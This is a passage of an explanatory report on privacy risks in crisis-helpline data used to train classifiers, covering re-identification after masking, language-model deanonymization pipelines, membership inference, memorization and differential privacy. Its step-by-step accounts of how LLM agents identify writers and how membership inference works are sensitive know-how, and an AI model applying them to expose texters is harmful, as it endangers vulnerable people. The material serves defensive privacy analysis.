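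An expert's judgement about what to remove suits crisis conversations better than a fixed list of identifiers, because no list can cover everything people might say about their lives. But that judgement depends heavily on correct assumptions about who might read the text. HHS says that data de-identified under either standard still carry some risk of re-identification.

### A fully masked message

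Suppose a helpline's archive contains this invented message, from which a program has removed every name and place:

> hi its NAME. NAME left me and took the twins to PLACE. im on nights at the hospital so nobody notices i dont sleep. cant see the point of any of it now

Suppose also that the reader knows the message came from a region with one million adults, perhaps because the helpline kept the area code. For illustration, say that 1 in 50 adults has twins, 1 in 200 works nights at a hospital, and 1 in 20 has recently separated from a partner. If these facts are independent of one another, the expected number of people who match all three is

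1,000,000 × 1/50 × 1/200 × 1/20 = 5.

A guess among the five would be right 20% of the time, more than twice the regulators' threshold. If the reader also learned that the writer was in their thirties, as very roughly 1 in 5 adults are, about one candidate would remain.

The facts may well not be independent. If night work strains relationships, so that 1 in 10 hospital night workers has recently separated, the number of candidates doubles to ten. If the reader knows only that the writer lives in a country with 50 million adults, there are about 250 candidates. To name any of them, the reader still needs a source, such as social media or local gossip, that shows who has twins and works nights.

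The details that identify this person are also the reasons they are in trouble, which makes it difficult to mask more of them. A crisis often begins with an unusual event or a combination of events, such as a death, a diagnosis, an arrest or a lost job. Counsellors ask about these events because they affect how much danger the person is in, and a crisis classifier learns from the answers. Replacing the twins, the hospital and the separation with "family and work problems" would make the writer much harder to find, but it would also make the message much less useful for training.

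### Codes that join conversations

Helplines often replace each phone number with a code so they can recognise people who come back. According to Imperial College London, Shout's data use a stable code for each mobile number and cover over a million texters and almost three and a half million conversations from March 2018 to December 2025.

If a helpline makes the code by putting the phone number through a hash function, anyone who knows the function could recover a UK mobile number from its code. The function always turns the same number into the same string of characters. Nobody can practically run it backwards, but there are at most a billion possible UK mobile numbers, so someone could compute the code for each one and look for a match. HHS therefore counts a code made this way as an identifier unless the calculation also includes a secret key. A randomly assigned code is safer, as long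 as the helpline keeps the table that connects codes to numbers away from researchers.

Even a random code links a person's conversations to each other. Someone might mention their twins in March, their night shifts in May and their age in July. Together, these details may fit only one person, even if each conversation alone could fit thousands.

Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, simulated this narrowing with 5,000 patients from an artificial population of 133,262. They revealed up to 11 ordinary facts about each patient one at a time, such as age by decade, marital status and main diagnosis. By the end, 79.9% of the patients matched fewer than five records and 64.6% matched only their own. A patient typically fell below five matches after seven facts, or after four if the rarest facts came first.

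The simulated population was only the size of a small city, so many more people would match in a whole country, but the facts were much more ordinary than those in a typical crisis story. The result also suggests that people who frequently contact a helpline are the most exposed. At Shout, these include many children. Texters aged 13 and under have had 16% to 34% more conversations each than the average texter.

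Giving each person a stable code lets the developer of a crisis classifier put all of that person's conversations in either the training data or the test data. If they appear in both, the model may do well on the test partly by recognising that person's situation. The developer can delete the codes after splitting the data, before anyone works with the text. Studies of repeat contacts require keeping the codes for longer, but most classifiers that read one conversation at a time don't.

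### The other people in the story

Texters rarely write only about themselves. A teenager may say that her father drinks and hits her mother, or that a friend has been cutting herself. These people never contacted the helpline or accepted its terms, and they usually don't know that the conversation exists.

Safe Harbor gives relatives, employers and household members some protection, because an organisation must remove their identifiers too. But masking a father's name doesn't remove the description of what he did. Labels that preserve relationships add to the problem. If a girl's father is labelled FATHER, anyone who identifies her immediately knows who he is. *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)* uses this kind of label in reports about children at risk, where a reader needs to know how the people are related. Readers of many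 crisis conversations need to know this too, since it matters whether the person who hurts the texter lives in the same home.

Even if texters agree to donate their conversations, they can't consent for the other people they mention. No helpline could trace all of those people, and it would be absurd to ask a violent father for permission to study what his daughter said about him. A fairer approach is to include the people mentioned when estimating the risk of re-identification, and to apply stricter limits to conversations that accuse someone or disclose another person's illness.

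### How a language model finds the writer

Until recently, identifying the writer of a masked text took an investigator hours, and most people were protected because nobody would bother. Language models can now sometimes do it in minutes. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, including 125 with scientists, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 scientists who seemed to discuss a published work and used a language model with web search to look for each work. The model found the publication for six of them. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

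Some matches were to single-author theses, but others were to publications with several authors and so did not point to one person. In several interviews, the AI interviewer's follow-up questions drew out details that together identified the person, although no single answer did. A counsellor's questions would draw out similar detail.

When Li reported this, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That is a reasonable answer if the participants understood what they had agreed to. A helpline couldn't give the same answer, because texters don't agree to have their conversations published.

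Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, divide this kind of attack into four stages:

1. Extract: a language model reads the text and lists facts that might help to identify the writer, such as their job, interests and past.
2. Search: a program converts the list into a set of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the known people whose profiles have the most similar numbers.
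3. Reason: a language model compares the closest candidates with the text and picks the best match, if any.
4. Calibrate: the system estimates how confident it is and gives no answer below a chosen threshold.

The last stage makes the attack practical on a large scale because the attacker can keep only the few matches that are very likely to be right.

Lermen and colleagues tested the stages on 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners also had accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. They removed names and links from the Hacker News accounts, then tried to find each person's account among about 89,000. Recall is the share of the 987 people whose account the system found. The older method is a version of a 2008 attack that matched anonymous Netflix film ratings with public ones.

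| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the full system would correctly link about 445 of the 987 people and make four or five mistakes. Most of the gain at that precision came from the reasoning stage.

These figures probably overstate the danger to people who try to stay anonymous, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. Everyone in the test had publicly connected their two accounts, so they may have been less careful about what they revealed. Every search also had a correct answer in the pool, which a real attacker couldn't count on.

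The team also tested an AI agent on Anthropic's interviews, having it search the web to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It named 11 people and gave no answer or refused in the other 22 cases. The researchers judged nine of the 11 names correct, a precision of 82%, but this figure is uncertain because they had to check the matches by hand against public information. A wrong match in a crisis archive could also cause harm by leading someone to believe that a neighbour or employee was suicidal when that person had never contacted the helpline.

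### What masking left behind

To measure such attacks properly, researchers need to know who each person is. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) therefore had a language model write 822 synthetic interviews based on public information about real people who had discussed their lives in question-and-answer threads on Reddit. They then tested 15 configurations of AI models, varying factors such as web access and how much the model reasoned. The five strongest configurations each identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people.

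Blocking web searches helped only partly, as three downloadable models still identified 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training. Asking the models to respect privacy helped more, but in 37% of the cases where a model then named nobody, the right name had already appeared in its search results. An attacker running a downloaded model can also leave out the privacy request.

Wen and Li also tried masking names with Presidio, Microsoft's widely used tool, on 143 transcripts that at least one model had identified before. At least one of 12 configurations still identified 85.3% of them. Kimi K3 reached 85.3% on its own, so the figure isn't high just because there were 12 configurations. Masking had changed only 0.42% of the characters. The words that gave people away were mostly ordinary ones, such as those describing a job, a project and how long it had lasted.

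The 85.3% comes from a sample of people whom a model had already found, all with a public presence, so it is not the share of all masked conversations that an attacker could identify. When Wen and Li searched all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they could verify a match for only 43, or 3.4%. Their checks were strict and may have missed some correct matches, but the gap is still large. Masking seems to do little to protect people who are easy to find, but many people would be hard to find even without it.

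### From public careers to private crises

No published study seems to have tested whether someone can re-identify people from helpline or counselling conversations. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from *Association of Health Care Work With Anxiety and Depression*, in which a program could identify a client's healthcare job from therapy transcripts even after the platform had removed names, places and dates. A useful clue to someone's identity can therefore survive masking, but nobody tried to find out who the clients were.

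A stranger with web search would likely do worse at identifying people from crisis conversations than from the interviews in both tests, because those interviews were about work, which leaves a public trail. Wen and Li found that even among people with a public presence, the models did far better with some jobs than others. Counting only high-confidence answers, average recall was 51% for professors and 6% for actors. A professor's field, employer and publications together often point to one person, while many actors share the same credits.

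A 13-year-old has no publications and probably no professional profile. About 9% of the Shout texters who gave their age in 2025 were 13 or under, and many adult texters also have little about them online. Lermen and colleagues cite research in which even the best language models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions. Court decisions are probably more like helpline conversations than interviews about research are, since they often describe the troubles of private people.

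Texters' conversations are unlikely to be short enough to protect them from being identified. The people in Wen and Li's interviews wrote about 800 words each on average, and many helpline conversations are about that long. Lermen and colleagues also found that people are easier to link when more details overlap. Among Reddit users who had discussed films in two different groups, the researchers could link 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten, at 90% precision.

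This suggests how a stranger might identify a texter who has no public career. Someone who texts a helpline may also describe the same week in a Reddit post, under a username that appears elsewhere. A local newspaper may have reported the accident or arrest that started the crisis. Nobody has measured how often such public information exists, and for most texters it probably doesn't. But it can appear later, for example if a former texter gives an interview about their recovery. Li makes the same point about scientists, whose unfinished projects become easier to identify once they publish them. Crisis Text Line and Shout keep de-identified text indefinitely, so they have to consider what people will be able to find in ten or twenty years.

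### People who already know the story

HHS explains that linking a record to a person requires details that set the record apart, a source that connects those details to names, and a way to match the two. A stranger usually lacks the source, but a parent, partner or classmate has it in their memory. They know that the twins left and who works nights at the hospital, so they can make the connection without software.

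Someone close to the texter may also recognise them from a detail that no program or trained reader would remove. *Barriers to sharing qualitative interview data* quotes a warning that a manner of speaking or a particular phrase can be enough to identify someone. A mother might recognise her son from the name he uses for his depression, or from a spelling mistake he always makes.

These readers can also do the most harm. A stranger who identifies a texter may have no interest in them, but an abusive partner could punish them for describing the abuse, and a classmate could tell the whole school. Young people may be more at risk from these readers because they live with their parents and see the same few hundred people every day, and having little about them online doesn't protect them.

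The risk that a texter will be recognised depends almost entirely on who can read the conversations. Suppose ten researchers each know 300 people well enough to recognise their stories, and all ten read the same 1,000 randomly chosen Shout conversations. Together they know 3,000 people, or about 1 in 23,000 of the UK population. If those people text Shout as often as anyone else, there is about a 4% chance that the sample includes one of them. If Shout published the archive, every texter's family, friends and enemies could search it.

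Researchers could test this risk directly. Former texters who agreed to take part could each nominate a friend or relative, who would try to pick out the texter's masked conversation from a set of, say, twenty similar ones, where a random guess would be right 5% of the time. A correct guess would reveal what the texter had written, so participants would have to choose conversations they were willing to share with that person. That would leave out the most sensitive conversations, and the result might not apply to them, but it would still be better evidence than an experiment on professors.

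### Rewriting the text

If masking names leaves too much identifying detail, a developer can have a language model rewrite it. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested a system called AURA that does this in stages. A model with web search first works out which details could identify the person. Another model then rewrites the transcript repeatedly until it can no longer infer those details. AURA compares the result with the original, blanks out only the passages that changed, and generates several sets of replacements. It picks the set that reveals the least about the person, and breaks ties by how much useful content remains.

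The team tested AURA and other methods on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews whose interviewees an AI agent had previously identified. Three AI models then tried to identify the interviewees from each version, and the ranges below run from the weakest attack to the strongest. The last column shows the share of facts about the person and their views that another model could still recover.

| Method | People identified, out of 53 | Content kept |
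|---|---|---|
| Masking names with Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One simple request to rewrite | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each transcript | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Differential privacy, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |
| Differential privacy, loosest setting | 4–10 | 59.3% |

Differential privacy, applied here to each word, makes random changes that put a mathematical limit on what the new text can reveal. At the strictest setting, it left nothing useful in the text. AURA balanced privacy and usefulness much better, but it offers no mathematical guarantee, and a future model might identify people that these three models couldn't.

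A helpline could run AURA's rewriting on its own computers, but the first stage needs web searches, which would send a search company queries based on a suicidal person's story. The versions of AURA that looked only for eight fixed attributes, such as age, location and occupation, didn't need that stage, but attackers identified between 3 and 14 people.

Another option is to replace true details with false ones. Wen and Li did this by changing less than 1% of the characters, and the models' average success at identifying the person fell from 75.1% to 34.2%. Some models detected the inconsistencies, attributed them to transcript errors, and still named the right person.

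For a crisis classifier, the greater worry is that rewriting may remove or change the signs of danger. If "my dad died on Tuesday" becomes "a relative died recently", the text loses the timing and some of the severity. If a program changes "tonight" to "next month", the label may become wrong. The 72% to 76% in the AURA test measures facts from interviews about work, so it doesn't show whether those signs survive in a rewritten crisis conversation. A developer could find out by training one classifier on original conversations and another on rewritten ones, then comparing their recall on unaltered conversations at the same precision.

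Rewriting a conversation also protects the texter least from people who know them. Changing the job title and town would mislead someone searching the web, but a former partner could still recognise the argument that led to the separation.

### Controlling who can read it

Controlled access protects people from being identified by strangers or relatives, who never see the conversations. It also leaves the text intact, so the classifier can learn from what people wrote. It should be the main defence for an archive of crisis conversations, with masking as a second layer in case someone with access is careless or curious.

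Crisis Text Line's pilot programme for academics cost about $900,000, Pisani and colleagues report. The helpline then switched to a few trusted partners and visiting researchers who worked on its premises. This was cheaper and more secure, but fewer outsiders could check the helpline's claims or study questions it hadn't thought of. A small helpline might not be able to afford either arrangement.

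Access controls also have to cover what teams could learn by combining their data. HHS describes one dataset with exact locations and broad age groups, and another with broad locations and exact ages. Each may be safe alone, but someone who could match the records would have both exact details. A helpline that gives teams different variables should therefore use different record codes for each team and check new requests against what it has already shared. It also has to control what leaves the secure machine, including the finished classifier, which can reveal something about its training data.

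Rewriting is more useful when text has to leave the helpline, for example as a small public test set. Even then, conversations that people have agreed to donate are better than the general archive, and the helpline should warn donors that someone they know may recognise them. Before releasing any text, the helpline should have several current AI models try to identify the people in it, on machines that don't send the text elsewhere. It should repeat the test on its stored archive every year or two, since a judgement made in 2019 couldn't have allowed for the models of 2026. If the risk has grown, the helpline can mask more of its own copy or delete it, but it can't recall copies it has already published.

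## What a trained classifier can reveal, and how to train with less real data

A classifier can reveal information about the helpline transcripts it was trained on, even if the transcripts themselves never leave a secure machine. Training fits the classifier to particular texts, so it usually scores them a little more confidently than similar texts it wasn't trained on. Someone who can see the scores may be able to use this difference to work out whose conversations the developer used.

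### How membership inference works

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a text tries to find out whether it was in the training data. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Give the classifier the text and note *p*, the probability it assigns to the correct label, such as "crisis".
2. Calculate the loss, −log *p*, which is small when the classifier is both confident and right.
3. Do the same for similar texts that can't have been in the training data.
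4. If the first loss is clearly lower than the others, conclude that the text was in the training data.

This version makes many mistakes, because some texts are easy for any classifier. "I want to die" would get a high crisis score whether or not the developer had trained on it. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) describes a stronger attack that corrects for this. The attacker trains many imitation classifiers, half on data that includes the text and half on data that doesn't, and checks which group's scores for the text are more like the real classifier's.

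Suppose the imitations typically give a message a probability of 0.90 if they trained without it and 0.99 if they trained with it, and the real classifier gives 0.98. The attack converts each probability to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so that the scores from each of the two groups of imitations roughly follow a bell curve. The three values become 2.2, 4.6 and 3.9. If each group has a standard deviation of 1, a score of 3.9 is about 3.3 times as likely if the message was in the training data as if it wasn't. An attacker who had thought there was a 10% chance that the message was in the training data would now put it at about 27%.

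### What membership would disclose

Crisis Text Line trained its neural networks on conversations that counsellors had tagged "Suicide". An attacker who proved that someone's conversation was in that set would therefore learn that the person had talked to a counsellor about suicide. If a training set mixes crisis conversations with others, the attacker can repeat the test with each label, and a strong signal for "crisis" would suggest that the conversation had that label.

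One objection is that anyone who has the message already knows what it says. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) makes a similar point about patient records, noting that the attack needs prior knowledge of the person and would be far more concerning if it worked with much less. It also found no statistically significant sign of membership in the model it tested.

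The objection limits the danger but doesn't remove it. A man in a custody dispute might find a draft message on his wife's old phone. She could say she wrote it on a bad evening and never sent it. Evidence that she had sent it to a crisis line, and that a counsellor had rated her high risk, would be much more damaging.

The attacker also needs to see the classifier's scores. A chatbot user sees only a banner, and a person who texts a helpline sees none of the classifier's output. The people best placed to attack a crisis classifier have a copy of it or can query it freely. They might be a software supplier or a research partner, or anyone if the helpline publishes the model. OpenAI's moderation model returns its self-harm scores to outside developers, though that alone doesn't show that it leaks anything.

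### Attacks on text classifiers

There seems to be no published attack on a real crisis classifier, so the evidence comes from classifiers trained on other text. Novak and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks on NLP Text Classifiers*, trained two classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and ran the simple attack on both. The attack did only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.56 against a model based on word counts and 0.58 against DistilBERT, a small neural network.

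Even these figures may be too high. The unseen sentences in the attack came from a separate collection, so the attack may partly have been telling the two collections apart. DistilBERT's average loss was 0.45 on those sentences, compared with 0.23 on other sentences it hadn't trained on.

In *SoK*, Amit, Goldsteen and Farkash (2024) trained RoBERTa, a larger network, on 13,000 tweets labelled as hateful or not, then tested how well an attack could identify which tweets were in the training data. They simulated a worst case in which the attacker could learn from 1,000 texts known to be in that data. The attack's AUC was 0.80, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the other tweets, it found just 2.6% of the training tweets. If one in ten of the texts an attacker tested at that threshold had been in the training data, only about 22% of the positive results would be right.

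The stronger attack can be more precise. Jebreel and Sánchez tested it on images and shopping records, with thresholds that a real attacker could set. Against image classifiers trained with standard precautions against overfitting, its precision was 91% when one in ten candidates was in the training data and 67% when one in a hundred was. Starting from a model already trained on other images lowered the 91% figure to 71%. That is still a concern, because an employer or a relative might well act on a 71% chance.

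Developers can reduce the leak with simple changes to training. When Novak and Abusaqer stopped training DistilBERT after two passes through the data instead of three, the attack's AUC fell from 0.58 to 0.57 and the classifier's accuracy hardly changed. Amit and colleagues found that larger batches and fewer passes also helped. As a simple warning sign, Jebreel and Sánchez suggest the ratio of average loss on unseen data to average loss on training data. The ratio stayed below 2 in their better-protected models. For DistilBERT, it was about 4.6 after three passes and 2.6 after two.

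### The people most exposed

Average results understate the risk to unusual people. Removing one of hundreds of texters who describe exam stress barely changes the classifier, but if only one texter describes a crisis on an oil rig, the classifier can learn about it only from that person. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Google researchers Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) use this effect to test models for leaks by planting invented, slightly odd texts in the training data, because these are the easiest to detect afterwards.

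In a crisis classifier, the rarest class usually contains the people in the greatest danger. Oversampling probably exposes them further. Balancing Sahar's chats this way would make the model process each imminent-risk chat nearly ten times in every pass. People who contact a helpline often may also be more exposed. Novak and Abusaqer cite earlier work on Reddit and Amazon text in which the attack's success depended partly on how much each user had written.

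Finding and deleting the exposed conversations is difficult. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the set of records their attack picked out most confidently changed a great deal from one training run to the next.

### Models that score and models that write

Training text is hard to extract from a classifier that returns only a score. In *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification*, Elmahdy, Inan and Sim (2022) tried to recover the last word of a string from a classifier's training data. They trained a network to sort Reddit posts into 100 forums and planted a string of ten random words 100 times in the forum with the fewest posts. They gave the classifier the first nine words with every possible tenth word and kept the 100 words that produced the highest scores for that forum.

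The missing word was among the 100 in nine of ten runs, compared with a 0.6% chance by guessing. When two words were missing, the attack succeeded in three of ten runs, and when three were missing, it always failed. When the string appeared only ten times in training, the attack found the last word in one of ten runs. The attack's good results also depended on decoy strings planted in the other forums. An attacker is therefore unlikely to recover a texter's story this way.

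A generative model, which writes text, can repeat its training data word for word. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) several existing models on 10,000 inpatient records. The models reproduced 3,192 names, dates and other protected identifiers. The researchers also read 200 outputs and found that 98 contained possibly sensitive details that standard identifier lists don't cover, such as diagnoses and family relationships. These models were trained to suggest diagnoses, so a narrow task doesn't make a generative model safe to share.

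Some repetition is harmless. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) found that much of what a model repeated was template text found in many patients' notes. The helpline equivalent would be a counsellor's standard greeting. But 37.5% of the passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient recurred across that patient's notes. A texter who tells the same story every month could be exposed in the same way.

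Membership inference also works much better on fine-tuned generative models. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compares the fine-tuned model with the original, looking only at words that the fine-tuned model fails to predict. If fine-tuning still mostly made the correct words more likely, the text was probably in the training data.

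The table compares their results with those of Amit and colleagues. It gives the share of training texts that each attack identified while wrongly flagging 1% of the other texts. Random guessing would score 1%. An adapter is a small set of added settings that the developer trains while leaving the original model unchanged.

| Model and training text | Whole model trained | Only an adapter trained |
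|---|---|---|
| Classifier (RoBERTa), film reviews | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Classifier (RoBERTa), tweets | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Generative (GPT-2), news | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| Generative (Llama-2), news | 99.0% | 17.6% |

The comparison is rough because the two teams used different attacks and texts, but the gap is very large. Adapters close most of it for a small model and less of it for a large one. For the classifier trained on tweets, an adapter also cut the attack's AUC from 0.80 to 0.58 without reducing accuracy. A helpline that only needs to sort its queue should therefore train a classifier that outputs a score, preferably with an adapter, rather than fine-tune a chatbot on its transcripts.

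### Differential privacy

Smaller adapters and shorter training make known attacks less successful, but they can't rule out a better attack next year. Differential privacy can, within a stated limit. Let *M* be the training method, which includes some randomness. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record, and let *S* be any set of possible results, such as all the classifiers that would give a certain message a score above 0.9. The method is differentially private if, for every such *D*, *D*′ and *S*,

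P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ.

In other words, including one person's data can't make any result more than e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance, δ. The allowance has to be tiny because a method that published one conversation in full, chosen at random from 10,000, could satisfy the definition with a δ of 1 in 10,000.

A smaller ε means stronger protection. The table ignores δ and shows what different values of ε would mean for an attacker who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a person's record was in the training data.

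| ε | e^ε | Highest the attacker's estimate could go |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 5 | 148 | 94% |
| 15 | 3.3 million | Over 99.99% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks usually do much worse. Against Amit and colleagues' privately trained classifiers, the attack's AUC was between 0.52 and 0.56, and it rose only slightly even when ε was too large to give a useful guarantee. A large ε may still help, but the developer is relying on tests of current attacks rather than a proof.

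### Training with clipping and noise

The usual method is DP-SGD, which Google and Meta have both used, according to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026). It adds clipping and noise to ordinary training. At each step, the developer:

1. picks a random batch of examples and works out the adjustment that each one calls for;
2. clips the adjustments, shrinking any that is longer than a limit *C* to exactly that length;
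3. adds them up, then adds random noise in proportion to *C*;
4. applies the result and records how much of the total ε the step has used.

With batch size *B* and step size η, the new settings are

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − (η/*B*) [Σᵢ clip(∇*L*(θₖ; *x*ᵢ), *C*) + noise].

Clipping limits how far any one example can move the classifier, and the noise hides whatever movement remains.

The privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one record. If a developer protects each conversation separately with an ε of 1, someone with ten conversations is protected only with an ε of about 10, and e¹⁰ is roughly 22,000. A helpline should therefore treat everything from one person as a single record, by clipping their combined adjustment or limiting how many of their conversations it uses. Until training is finished, it has to keep the codes that link each person's conversations.

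Noise does the most damage to rare classes, because it has to be large enough to hide one person however few people the class contains. Suppose a phrase appears in 400 of 10,000 ordinary conversations and 4 of 100 crisis conversations, which is 4% of each. If the noise changes each count by up to 3, the measured rate stays between 3.97% and 4.03% for ordinary conversations but could be anywhere from 1% to 7% for crisis conversations. The classifier can still learn what ordinary conversations look like, but it learns much less accurately what a crisis looks like, so it is likely to miss more crises.

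Clipping can make this worse, because an unusual cry for help that the classifier scores badly produces a large adjustment, and clipping cuts large adjustments the most. Oversampling the rare class also has a drawback, since repeating someone's conversation increases their influence and so requires more noise.

### Private training on mental-health text

In *Benchmarking Differential Privacy and Federated Learning for BERT Models*, Basu, Singha Roy and colleagues (2021) trained four networks to detect signs of depression in tweets. Without the noise added for privacy, RoBERTa's accuracy was 84%, but at an ε of 15, which guarantees almost no privacy, it averaged 40%. BERT fell from 76% to 59%. ALBERT, a smaller network, started lower and lost much less, going from 65% to 60%.

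The averages come from only three runs each, with standard deviations of up to 24 percentage points. RoBERTa was more accurate at an ε of 0.5 than at 15, although a lower ε means more noise, which should reduce accuracy. The study reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show how many depressed people the models missed because of the noise.

This was a hard test because there were only 2,477 training tweets. Noise matters less when more people contribute, so a helpline as large as Kids Help Phone could plausibly get much better results, at least for common problems. But even in a large archive, relatively few chats would involve imminent risk. Before adopting private training, a helpline should compare recall on its rarest and most urgent cases with and without noise, at the same precision. *FedMentor* (2025), which proposes adapting the protection to different kinds of mental-health text, notes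 that few studies have applied differential privacy in this field.

### Training on other people's text, or on none

Training on public posts avoids using the conversations of the helpline's own texters, but the people who wrote the posts didn't volunteer for a depression dataset either. Basu and colleagues point out that a user can make an account private after researchers have copied its tweets. Membership inference would work on these posts too, and could reveal that an annotator had labelled someone as suicidal.

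Another option is to give a general language model written instructions and no training examples. The model never learns from the helpline's transcripts, so it can't leak them. But it still has to read each new message, so if another company runs it, the helpline has to send that company what people write in a crisis. Performance also varies widely. Mixtral missed nearly all the high-risk cases at krisenchat without examples, while Verily's newer filter, described below, found nearly all the crises in a much easier test.

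Federated training lets several organisations build a classifier together without pooling their conversations. Each organisation trains a copy on its own machines and sends only the updated model weights to a central server, which averages them and sends back the new version for another round. This could help small helplines that can't legally share transcripts or have too few crisis conversations to train a classifier alone.

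Basu and colleagues simulated ten such participants. Without noise, BERT's accuracy was 80% when each had a similar mix of tweets and 74% when the mixes differed, as they would between a children's helpline and a veterans' one. Federated training lets each helpline keep its own transcripts, but it doesn't prevent membership inference, because the finished classifier was still trained on everyone's conversations. A helpline that also wants to limit what the classifier reveals has to add noise.

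### Verily's invented messages

The last substitute for real data is invented text. In October 2025 the health technology company Verily published a test of its crisis filter on 1,800 messages written by language models. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes the filter as a GPT-type model with detailed instructions. The filter first detects whether a message shows a crisis, then identifies which of eight kinds it is.

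Half of the messages described crises, with 100 each for abuse, neglect, eating disorders, psychosis, self-harm, suicide, substance misuse, violence towards others and mixtures of these. The other 900 were about topics such as appointments, insurance, test results and diet. More than half of the messages included deliberate mistakes in spelling, grammar or punctuation to make them look like real texts. Two clinicians labelled every message as crisis or non-crisis, with a kappa of 0.99. With equal classes, that means they disagreed on about nine messages.

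The team also used 794 messages from a public NVIDIA dataset, and half of these were also crises. People wrote them, but not as real users of a service. Two clinicians checked the existing labels and changed 6.9% of them. The table compares Verily's filter with OpenAI's moderation model and NVIDIA's NeMo guardrail. The last two rows show the precision that Nelson and colleagues project for when 1% of messages are crises.

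| | Verily | OpenAI | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Verily's messages | 99.0% | 41.9% | 75.9% |
| False alarms, out of 900 | 7 | 1 | 220 |
| Recall, outside messages | 98.2% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| False alarms, out of 397 | 56 | 40 | 45 |
| Precision at 1%, Verily's messages | 56% | 81% | 3% |
| Precision at 1%, outside messages | 7% | 8% | 7% |

The filter's recall stayed high on the outside messages, but its false-alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 14.1%. In the half-and-half tests its precision fell only from 99.2% to 87.5%, but at a base rate of 1%, about 14 out of 15 flags on messages like the outside ones would be wrong. Nelson and colleagues accept that people would have to check the filter's alerts.

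The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other two products, which weren't built to find every kind of crisis on Verily's list. For example, OpenAI's model flagged only 10% of the messages about neglect. But it also missed about a third of those about suicide, which it is supposed to detect. NVIDIA's results on the outside messages may be inflated, because NVIDIA trained its guardrail on that dataset.

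### Were the examples too easy?

Near-perfect agreement between clinicians can simply mean that the definition was clear. It confirms that the language models wrote what the team asked for, but not that their messages are as hard to judge as real ones, and there are good reasons to think they aren't.

By the team's count, 91.1% of the crisis messages stated the danger explicitly. The non-crisis half covered topics such as billing and blood tests. None of the listed topics includes the cases that make real detection difficult, such as grief without danger, a dark joke, a crime story or worry about a friend. A filter could therefore sort most messages correctly just by checking whether they were about emotional trouble. Half of the messages were no longer than 12 words, and none came with earlier conversation. Psychologists and volunteers agreed much less often about Sahar's real chats.

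The low recall of OpenAI's model is the best counterevidence, because it shows that some software can miss messages that clinicians find easy to classify. But much of the shortfall comes from categories the model doesn't cover and from a threshold that produced only one false alarm.

The filter's 99% recall may also overstate how well it works. Nelson and colleagues write that they developed it using the 1,800 messages, and they don't mention keeping any back for testing. Both clinicians who labelled those messages worked for Verily. The result shows that the filter can recognise a plainly stated crisis, but it is much weaker evidence of how the filter would do on a helpline.

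Low and colleagues use "content validity" to mean whether a test covers the full range of ways people express something. Invented messages are weakest in this respect because their range depends on what the developer thought to ask for. They are still useful for checking that a classifier handles known slang or rare categories, and a developer can publish them without exposing anyone. A better set would include many more safe but upsetting messages and keep the ones clinicians disagree about.

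### Synthetic text made from real transcripts

A developer can make invented conversations more realistic by fine-tuning a generative model on real transcripts and having it write new ones. The new conversations may not be anonymous, even though no texter wrote them, because the model may have memorised parts of the transcripts. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) found that the output of such a model can leak significant information about the text it was trained on.

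Synthetic data can leak information about a real transcript without copying a sentence from it, because one unusual transcript can slightly shift the words and ideas across thousands of synthetic conversations. Mitchell and colleagues detect this by training a second model on the synthetic text alone, then checking whether it assigns higher probability to texts they planted in the original data than to similar texts they left out. In their experiments with company emails, someone who had only the synthetic text could identify many of the planted texts and reconstruct parts of some.

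A helpline could run the same check by planting invented crisis stories among its transcripts before training the generator. If the second model can pick out the planted stories, the helpline shouldn't release the synthetic conversations. If it can't, that is only partly reassuring, because a better attack might find leaks that this audit missed.

*Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (2022) describes the stronger solution, which is to train the generator with clipping and noise. Everything it writes then has the same privacy guarantee, however many conversations the developer produces and whatever anyone does with them. Rare cases are still a problem, because a generator that has barely learned what an imminent crisis sounds like can't write convincing examples of one. If a helpline needs those cases in full detail, it should leave out the noise, keep the synthetic conversations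 on the same locked machine as the transcripts, and give them the same protection.

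## How interventions change the data that the next classifier learns from

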